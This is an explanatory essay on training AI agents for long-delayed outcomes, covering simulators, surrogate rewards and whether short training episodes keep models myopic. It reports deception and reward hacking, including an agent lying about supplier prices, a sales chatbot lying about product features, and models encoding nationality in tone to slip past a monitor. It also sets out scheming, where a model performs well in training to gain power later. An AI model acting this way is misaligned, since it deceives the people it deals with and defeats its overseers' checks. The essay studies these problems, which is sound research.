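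Small harms are easy to miss. CAST needed about 1,500 patients to identify drugs that more than doubled the death rate, and it did so only after some of those patients had died. If the increase had been a tenth as large, a trial would have needed roughly 65 times as many patients to detect it with the same confidence.

For an agent in training, the main difficulty is the time between checks. At the pace of Alibaba's flagship run, the surrogate would guide about 16,700 model updates in three years. Developers would then learn whether the surrogate had worked for the programs written at the beginning, and could correct it. But in the meantime the agent might have found a different way to raise its score, which they would discover only after another wait.

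Developers can reduce this risk by penalising the model for moving too far from the version whose results are known, as they already do when training with reward models. A strong penalty keeps the agent close to behaviour for which the surrogate has been tested, but it also rules out improvements that require very different behaviour.

Intermediate results can expose some problems sooner. Athey and colleagues recommend holding back later measurements, such as employment in the second year, to test predictions made from the first. Similarly, a developer could check a first-month surrogate after one year by asking programmers to modify the code. This would probably catch the twelve copies of the tax rate, if someone thought to request a change to the rate. It would be less likely to catch a design that couldn't handle a kind of tax that didn't exist yet.

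## Can simulation or past records supply the missing years?

Surrogates predict a program's third-year results from its first few months. A developer could instead include a third year in the training episode. A simulator might generate that year in hours or days, and archives hold records of many real programs that ran that long. Either source could in principle close the horizon gap, but the simulated or recorded year may differ from the one the agent's own actions would have led to.

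### 45,000 years of Dota 2

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system described earlier, is the best-known use of simulated time. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that the system was playing 180 years of games against itself every day. By the time it beat the world champions in April 2019, it had played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months. OpenAI put the average at 250 years a day.

Each game behind these figures ran at only about half normal speed. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that slowing the games down let them run slightly more than twice as many at once. A 45-minute game took about an hour and a half, and 250 years a day works out to roughly 180,000 games in progress at any time. Simulation gave OpenAI enormous throughput, but the longer wait for each result was acceptable only because a game of Dota is short.

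Even so, an early version ran into trouble because the machines finished a whole game before sending it for training. By then the model could have gone through thousands of small weight updates, and learning from the old data was often useless or destructive. The final version sent a fragment about once a minute and used a value function to estimate how the rest of the game would go. In tests, training slowed significantly when the data came from a model about eight versions old, a lag of only a few minutes.

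Berner and colleagues also tested whether longer horizons improved play. They took an agent trained with an effective horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. Agents with longer horizons won more games, up to the longest horizon tested (12 minutes), though the gains shrank. OpenAI Five's final horizon was 14 minutes. But a second agent, trained from scratch with a horizon of at most six minutes, won over 98% of its games against the original, so the extension beyond six minutes probably mattered little.

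OpenAI's simulator was the game itself, an advantage that is rare outside games. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work in any two-team contest that developers can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel, but few jobs fit that description.

### A simulated year of trading

To shorten a year, a simulator has to skip the time when nothing happens. Business simulators do this, for example by jumping from one evening to the next morning. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them, while many shopping tests end with a single transaction.

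In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500, a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco and one year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email and sets prices. Sales depend on the weekday, the season, the weather and the price. Deliveries can arrive late, and suppliers can go out of business. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so a bad contract signed in March can still lower it.

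Early agents often failed long before then. In one run from *Vending-Bench* (2025), which describes the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. It treated its orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived, failed to restock the machine, and announced that the business had closed. It then complained about the continuing daily fees.

Current models usually finish the year with a profit. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's average.

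Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7. In his talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) connects Opus 4.8's drop to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of training meant to teach business skills. If he is right, long practice at coding doesn't fully prepare a model to run a business, so its training needs a simulated business too.

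Other simulators cover supermarkets, online shops and start-ups, and their designers face a trade-off between bargaining and repeatability. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), language models write the suppliers' replies in Vending-Bench, so agents can bargain but a run can't be repeated exactly. YC-Bench, a start-up simulator, uses clients that follow fixed rules, so its simulated year is repeatable, but it has no suppliers to bargain with.

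Andon Labs uses its simulator as a test, but a developer could train an agent on something similar. The fees would be affordable. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104, so 24,576 attempts, the number in Alibaba's smaller run, would cost about $2.6 million. Time is harder to save because the agent still has to reason through the whole year. Andon Labs reports 60 to 100 million output tokens per run. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, that takes seven to twelve days, so the simulated year passes only 30 to 50 times as fast as a real one. A training run with the same proportions as Alibaba's flagship would last about four to seven months, still far less than 17 to 19 years.

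Simulation saves more time when the agent acts only at the start. The agent could write the billing program in two hours, and other agents could then make three simulated years of changes to it in a few more hours.

### Showing raters what happened next

A developer doesn't have to simulate a whole business if the missing information is a single consequence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers, for example on which television to buy. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is based on a rating given at the end of the conversation. Suppose a customer wants 8K resolution and none of the televisions has it. A chatbot that says one does may get a good rating, because the customer hasn't found out yet.

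Liang and colleagues moved the rating to after the purchase. A simulated customer talked to the chatbot and chose a product or nothing. A world model, which predicts what happens next, then showed whether the product met the customer's requirement. After that, a simulated rater compared the service with that in another conversation. Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the rater and the world model in the main experiments. Under this setup, the lie about 8K resolution tended to lose the reward it had previously earned.

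To measure the real benefit to the customer, the researchers gave a score of −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the benefit score fell below zero, whereas both rose when training used simulated outcomes.

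Two of the trained chatbots were then tested on 200 people, who rated the service after the conversation and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

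The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The result is good evidence that simulating a consequence can improve training and that real people benefit. But the consequence was simple, since each product had a fixed list of features and the simulation only had to show whether one of them was there. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences with many stages would need a more adaptable simulation.

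They also argue that the method can help even if the world model is inaccurate. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's instructions, so the chatbot can't use persuasive language to get a more favorable prediction. But the chatbot would still be rewarded for finding the world model's mistakes. If the world model overestimated how long cheap televisions last, the chatbot would learn to recommend them, even without lying.

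### A 1% error for 260 weeks

Mistakes matter more in longer simulations because each simulated week starts from the result of the one before. Suppose a simulator gets a shop's bank balance wrong by 1% each week. Over five years, or 260 weeks, the total error depends on what one assumes about the weekly ones. If they all point upwards and each builds on the last, the final balance is too high by a factor of:

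1.01²⁶⁰ ≈ 13.3

Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Weekly errors | Error after a week | After a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always too high, each building on the last | 1% | 68% | 1,229% |
| Too high or too low at random | 1% | typically 7% | typically 16% |
| Always too high, but half of the accumulated error fades each week | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Errors fade when something pulls the simulation back towards reality, as when a shop's sales depend mostly on the season and only slightly on the previous week. All three simulators would do equally well in a one-week test, so short tests can't show whether a simulator is reliable over five years. Testing them against a year of real trading would expose the worst of them.

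Even a 13-fold error can be harmless if it affects every attempt equally. GRPO usually normalises scores within each group, so multiplying every balance by 13 leaves the advantages unchanged. Errors that favour particular actions are more dangerous. Suppose a shop that charges very high prices would really have half as much money at any given time as one that charges normal prices, but the simulator overstates its balance by an extra 1% each week because it leaves out customers who warn their friends. After 70 weeks, the two shops appear to have the same amount of money. After five years, the expensive shop appears to have more than six times as much, and training would teach the agent to overcharge.

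Agents already use tactics in simulations that might fail in reality. In one run of Vending-Bench 2, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. A real supplier might check the claim, or find out later and refuse to deal with the agent again. Training an agent on its final balance in a simulator that leaves out these consequences rewards lying.

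A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a simulation. Petersson describes a run in which Anthropic's Fable considered refusing a refund for a defective item because the customer wasn't real and so couldn't be harmed. That reasoning would make the simulated year a poor guide to how the model treats real customers, even if the simulator were otherwise accurate.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

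Records of real events contain no simulator error. If a model's training text ends in January, a developer can ask it about events in the following months and immediately score its answers against what happened. Although an election happens only once, a model can make a thousand separate forecasts of it, and GRPO can compare them.

A common score for such forecasts is the Brier score:

(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, that forecast averages 0.21, while an exaggerated forecast of 90% averages 0.25. The score therefore encourages calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

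In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers were already known. The model roughly matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 and was better calibrated. Its Brier score was about 0.19, while always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the forecasts were useful but left a lot of uncertainty.

The main risk is that the search results or the question itself will reveal the answer. A search tool may return a page edited after the event, or a question may exist only because its author knew that something had happened. If a model with a true average score of 0.20 could see the answer to one question in ten, its average would improve to 0.18, which could easily be mistaken for better forecasting.

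Past records also limit how far ahead the questions can reach, because the most capable models have already read about the many five-year outcomes in those records. A model whose training text ends in January 2026 can be scored in October 2026 only on outcomes up to nine months past that cutoff. To practise five-year forecasts on results known by then, it would need training text that ended by October 2021. A developer could train a new model on only that older text, but the model would miss five years of science, software and news.

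*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Its software generates an average of 2,047 questions a day and stores each of the model's attempts. Once an event is decided, the software calculates the reward for the stored attempt and updates the model. *FutureWorld* reports that predictions improved over the course of this training. But training must again wait for events to happen, so a question about 2031 would produce no reward until 2031.

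### Records of what other people did

An agent also has to choose actions, and past records show only what followed the actions that somebody took. Petersson gives an example from a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs lets AI models manage. When the team asked GPT to justify the opening hours, it examined past sales and concluded that the hours were already the best possible because there were no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

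The more decisions a plan contains, the less likely any record is to match it. Suppose a model would make the same choice as the person in the record 90% of the time. About 12% of records would match the model's choices throughout a 20-decision plan, but only about one in 38,000 would over 100 decisions. Training on the rest requires guessing what would have happened if the person had made the model's choices.

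Hidden causes can mislead here, as they can with surrogates. Companies often cut prices when they are already failing, so an agent could forecast their bankruptcies correctly and still wrongly learn that the price cuts caused them.

Andon Labs has tried combining records with simulation by copying a real business at a chosen moment, along with the agent's whole history there, and simulating what comes next. It used this method to replay an incident in which Gemini, running a radio station, played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

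The models also showed fewer signs of recognising that they were in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The method suits a single decision with an immediate result, like this one. If the copied business ran for five more years, nearly everything in it would again come from the simulator, and errors could build up.

### Where the substitutes are credible

Simulation works best when the simulator follows the same rules as the real thing. A copy of an application can run the same kind of code as the original, and practice on such copies more than tripled the success rate in the AppWorld experiment described earlier. Some physical skills also transfer. OpenAI trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation to turn a block, and the hand could then turn a real one. In both cases, checking the simulator against reality takes minutes rather than years. A copy of an email service is much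 less useful for simulating a five-year correspondence, because people write the replies.

Past records work best for events that would have happened whatever the agent did. The billing program is a promising case because tax laws don't depend on it. A developer could give an agent the tax rules of October 2023, have it write the program, and then apply the real changes of the next three years one at a time, measuring how much work each takes. Three years of changes would fit into one training episode. The model might remember the changes and prepare for them, so the developer would need to use obscure rules or altered ones. The test couldn't include kinds of tax that nobody had introduced by 2026, or show how programmers will work in 2029.

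A small shop is a harder case. Andon Labs drew on its real vending machines when it designed the second simulator, but a profit in the simulator doesn't guarantee one in a real business. Petersson reports that the real café and a shop in San Francisco were mostly doing badly while the best models made money in the simulator. The comparison is imperfect because a café is more complicated to run than a vending machine, and both businesses had unusual publicity.

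No validated simulator exists for the first five years of a company, the effects of an election campaign or the long-term safety of a new kind of drug. To validate one, researchers would need to compare its predictions with real results after five or ten years, for a wide range of decisions. Old records could provide some of these comparisons, but they would cover decisions that people made under past conditions. A new drug or a company run by agents could differ from those conditions in ways that no record covers.

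## Does a system trained on short episodes remain short-sighted?

Most slow outcomes have no reliable simulator, so developers will probably keep training agents on episodes that end long before the consequences of the agents' work appear. The length of an episode limits only what the reward covers, and a model may still be able to plan further ahead and may have longer-term aims. Agents that ignored later consequences would reassure people who fear AI systems with long-range plans of their own, but they would frustrate anyone who wants a program that lasts.

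### Reward, planning and aims

For the billing program, the reward covers the two hours of the episode. The model may be able to plan much further ahead than that. It was trained on text about past tax reforms and software that aged badly, so it may be able to explain how to build a program that survives ten years of changes. An aim, as distinct from an ability to plan, is something the model would make sacrifices for. If it had ten minutes left and could either pass one more test or restructure the code so that the tax rate is easier to change in three years, its choice would be some evidence of what it aims at.

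Models often plan further ahead than the period their reward covers. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that models trained to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs. Skills can also carry over from short tasks to longer ones, as the experiments on horizon generalization showed.

Aims are harder to infer because different aims can lead to the same rewarded actions. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines training an AI to collect gold coins, with a reward based on the number it has after ten minutes. The AI might learn to want coins within the ten minutes, or it might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. One way to write the possibilities is:

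value = coins during the episode + w × coins afterwards

Suppose training rewards an AI only for coins it collects in the current episode, but the AI may also value later coins, each at w times a current one. It can take ten coins now, or nine now and 100 tomorrow, after the episode ends. It prefers the second option if w is above 0.01, but that option earns one coin less in training, so training makes the choice less likely. If no such trade comes up in training, an AI with w = 0 and one with w = 1 can behave identically and earn the same reward.

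Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period over which training directly pressures a model to optimize for outcomes. If training ran from January to July, this period could not exceed six months, because no update could have depended on anything later. This limits only the direct training pressure, so the model could still end up with goals that extend further. Evolution, for example, has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about the next trillion.

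There is some evidence that models don't sacrifice immediate reward for later reward that wasn't counted in training. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) considers a language model that writes "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions are improbable and would score badly as predictions, but after about ten, the next "blah" is easy to predict. A model that maximized its total score over a long text might accept the early losses, but GPT-3 doesn't do this. However, GPT-3 was trained on human-written text, so it had no chance to learn that its own output could make later predictions easier.

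### Why aims might outlast the episode

Carlsmith's main concern is a "schemer", a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A schemer needs aims that extend beyond the episode, and he discusses several ways such aims could arise.

A model trained on short episodes could still develop long-term goals, because goals don't usually come with a deadline. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem may simply learn the goal of solving it, with no five-minute limit attached. A model also may not measure time as its developers do. An office assistant trained with a budget of 100 clicks might learn to pursue results within 100 clicks, which could take minutes in training but weeks in an office where people are slow to reply. A model might also start with a jumble of habits and impulses and later settle on a simpler goal with no time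 limit. Carlsmith compares this to people who come to care about the distant future after studying ethics, although he points out that many thoughtful people don't.

His main argument on the other side is that training does not directly support long-term aims and penalises them whenever they reduce the reward. If the model spent its five minutes writing an open letter urging mathematicians to solve the problem within a century, it would get no credit. Developers can also look for long-term aims by offering the model trades like nine coins now and 100 tomorrow.

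This test works best before the model can detect that it is in training. After that, a model whose goal is to collect coins over all time might take the ten coins because taking the nine would lead developers to change that goal. Its behaviour would then look the same as that of a short-sighted model.

Training could also lengthen a model's aims because a schemer tries hard to score well, and training rewards high scores. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen easily. Training changes a model in small steps that each have to improve the reward, and a slightly longer-term aim may not improve it, because it may not lead to scheming. He asks whether a tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants time with his family could make him devote himself to the distant future. But he doesn't rule it out, since networks have so many parameters that intuitions about what small steps can achieve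 are unreliable.

### Whether longer episodes make longer aims more likely

Carlsmith thinks that training on longer episodes makes a model at least somewhat more likely to develop aims that extend beyond the episode. An agent that has practised on month-long tasks will be used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so less would have to change for it to start pursuing them. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes. He considers whether this might be because an unlimited goal is simpler, but he doesn't see why "a month" would be less simple than "five minutes".

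However, training on month-long episodes does no more to directly encourage aims about the year five trillion than training on five-minute episodes does. At either length, training also penalizes a system for sacrificing reward within the episode.

Long episodes could be dangerous even if the model's goals did not extend beyond them. A model whose only goal was its reward at the end of a month-long episode would have a reason to help seize control of the scoring system if doing so could increase that reward before the month ended. Its behavior could look a lot like a schemer's.

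Short episodes can also be used to teach long-term aims. Carlsmith describes a developer who wants a model to maximise a company's profit over a year and rewards actions that look likely to raise it, instead of waiting for the result. The model may learn only to impress the evaluator, but it may come to care about profit itself, in which case training episodes of a few minutes will have produced a year-long aim. Safety training similarly aims to make a chatbot refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody intends to set it off for ten years.

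The surrogate rewards that developers use because they can't wait for long-term results may therefore make models less myopic, but they may also teach the wrong long-term aim. For example, an evaluator may be able to tell that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years but not that it will also seriously harm others. A reward based on the results after three years could reflect that harm.

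Carlsmith warns against changing the reward for an old episode, because a model could learn to care that nobody ever lowers its recorded reward. It would then have a reason to protect that record indefinitely. Rescoring the billing program after three years would be this kind of change.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The period that affects training can be longer than what developers call an episode. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. When the agent cooperates, it loses half a point on that move but gains a full point on the next.

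| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives a higher reward on the current move, but an agent that always defects gets −½ per move, which is less than the 0 it would get by always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learning algorithm counted only the current reward. As intended, agents trained in the ordinary way almost always learned to defect.

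The researchers then added population-based training as an outer loop around the original training. It trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The discount factor in the inner loop was still 0, but many agents now learned to cooperate. Cooperation became more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for the outer loop to copy. More frequent replacement also made cooperation more common.

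If the outer loop compares agents after, say, ten moves, it can favour patience because agents that cooperated early have had time to benefit. But Krueger and colleagues found cooperation even when the outer loop compared agents after every move. Their explanation is that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated on the last move too, so it is already receiving the benefit. Comparing only the latest rewards then favours cooperators, although nothing in the system adds up rewards over time.

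Even without an outer loop, a similar correlation affected Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on the previous move, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −½, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. This can bring the two estimates close together. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time even though its discount factor was 0.

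Moving agents between copies of the environment largely removed the effect of population-based training. Each agent's cooperation then benefited whichever agent took its place, so it no longer gave the cooperator an advantage. Agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and agents were replaced very frequently.

Each of these agents had only one adjustable number, and we can't tell from their cooperation whether they wanted anything. But the experiment shows that a developer can set the discount factor to 0 and still get behaviour whose benefits come only later.

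### Developers as an outer loop

Companies also choose between models after training, sometimes using results that take much longer to arrive than any training reward. Suppose a company releases eight versions of an assistant to different groups of customers and builds its next model from the version whose customers cancelled least over six months. Even if every training episode lasted four hours, this choice would depend on customer behavior over a period about 1,100 times as long.

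Selection of this kind could favour billing programs that last, but also programs that nobody can change without the assistant, since their owners would have to keep subscribing. The company's retention figures might look the same in both cases.

The second test by Krueger and colleagues is closer to this situation. They simulated a news site where seeing an article increased readers' interest in its subject, and readers used the site more or less depending on how much they liked the top article. The recommender had to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers shifted faster. The outer loop selected for accuracy, and a recommender can become more accurate if its readership becomes more predictable. The outer loop increased these changes only among recommenders that were already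 fairly accurate. Moving recommenders between environments, which had worked in the prisoner's dilemma, didn't work well here.

The evidence that companies select on long-term results is stronger than the evidence that this makes their models far-sighted. The long experiments that Sigerson and colleagues described mostly tested individual changes to a product. The news site was a simulation built to allow such effects, so it can't show how strong they are in a real company.

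Carlsmith expects selection by researchers to influence models much less than training does, so little that it can be ignored when estimating the chance of scheming. A rough calculation supports him. Choosing the best of eight models conveys at most three bits of information, while the scores in the AppWorld run described earlier could convey up to 259,200 bits. Selection in population-based training also happens far more often than selection through product releases, and it copies the winners' weights directly, while a company that trains each new model from scratch passes on less. Still, selection could preserve a long-term aim that arose for some other reason, because it keeps the whole winning model.

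### A dispute over long-term agents

If long-term aims can arise without a direct reward, it matters whether developers should try to build agents with long horizons at all. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that "long-term planning agents" have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. It therefore proposes that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so. *Position*, a 2025 paper on regulating AI agents, would instead base regulation on sequences of autonomous actions, which regulators could observe without knowing an agent's aims.

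Barak and Edelman doubt that long-term goals would give an AI system a decisive advantage. They count winning a chess game or writing software to a specification as short-term goals, because someone can judge the finished result. By that standard, the four-hour programming tasks in today's training are still short-term. A long-term goal would be something like running a company or a country for years.

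They argue that extra intelligence helps less as the horizon grows. A powerful weather model easily beats a simple one for the next few days, but neither beats the seasonal average for a date far enough ahead. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another. They also argue that an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people who use short-term AI tools. A human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers might do about as well as an AI chief executive with the same staff.

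Barak and Edelman cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors and 1 for economists. If information processing were the key to long-term success, Barak and Edelman would expect the people at the top to come from the highest 0.1%. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies choose their leaders for many reasons and the differences between Swedish men are small next to those that may develop between people and machines. The weather argument is stronger, but it concerns prediction. An agent that can't foresee the third year can still prepare for several possibilities and change course as events happen.

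Barak and Edelman also argue that training on a short objective will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the two are connected. For example, an AI programmer that is rewarded for passing tests might later get to write the tests as well. It could then write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to earn easy rewards afterwards. They consider this worry unfounded, because training maximised the reward for each task separately. DeepMind tested a very similar case in its experiments.

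### Training on single steps with long-term approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar and colleagues leave out the rewards that come later in the episode and train each action on:

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, and the overseer must make it without observing what the action led to. The discount factor is in effect 0, yet the agent can learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, provided that the overseer can see why they are worthwhile.

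MONA is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps. In the first experiment, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The score for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. It got a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

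This partly supports Barak and Edelman. The model learned to set up easy rewards for itself when a single episode included both steps, but not when training treated each step separately. A longer episode can reward a trick that would have gone unrewarded in a shorter one.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. With MONA, decisions didn't depend on nationality,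 and the model did roughly as well as it could without that information.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. The second point makes cheating worthwhile unless it takes 100 or more extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, and cheating became more likely as that number grew.

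This is evidence from 2025 that a longer optimization horizon can change what an agent does. It doesn't show that the agent's aims changed, because an algorithm calculated the best actions for the same reward each time. None of these experiments trains language models on short and long episodes and then checks what they would sacrifice for a result after the episode ends. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that MONA only removes an incentive. A model with a "character" from other parts of its training might still carry out a plan that MONA never rewarded.

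### The cost of relying on approval

An agent trained with MONA gives up good strategies along with bad ones if the overseer doesn't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In the grid experiment, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when the approval was less accurate, though some horizons still gave good results without cheating. The two language-model experiments had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence of how much performance would be lost on tasks with hundreds of decisions. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, in which developers can probably still detect and correct cheating.

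MONA would avoid some of the difficulties of long episodes. Each step gets its own score, which makes credit assignment much easier, and nobody has to wait three years. But someone has to judge each step. If each request to the model counted as a step, and every attempt were as long as the 636-request one that Wang and colleagues examined, an update from 512 attempts would need about 326,000 judgements. Larger steps would reduce the number but leave more room for cheating within a step, which MONA can't prevent.

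The approval is also a proxy, and it is hard to correct because the method doesn't allow outcomes to be used. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan experiment on the later decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone. They raise a similar objection to the simulated outcomes that Liang and colleagues showed to raters. For more capable systems, they think it is safer to judge actions without seeing their results.

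For the billing program, an experienced programmer could approve or reject each module on the day the agent wrote it. If the programmer's idea of maintainable code was wrong, the agent would learn the same mistake. Adjusting the approvals to match how the agent's own programs turned out after three years could fix that, but it would also start rewarding whatever produced those results, including tricks the programmer hadn't noticed.
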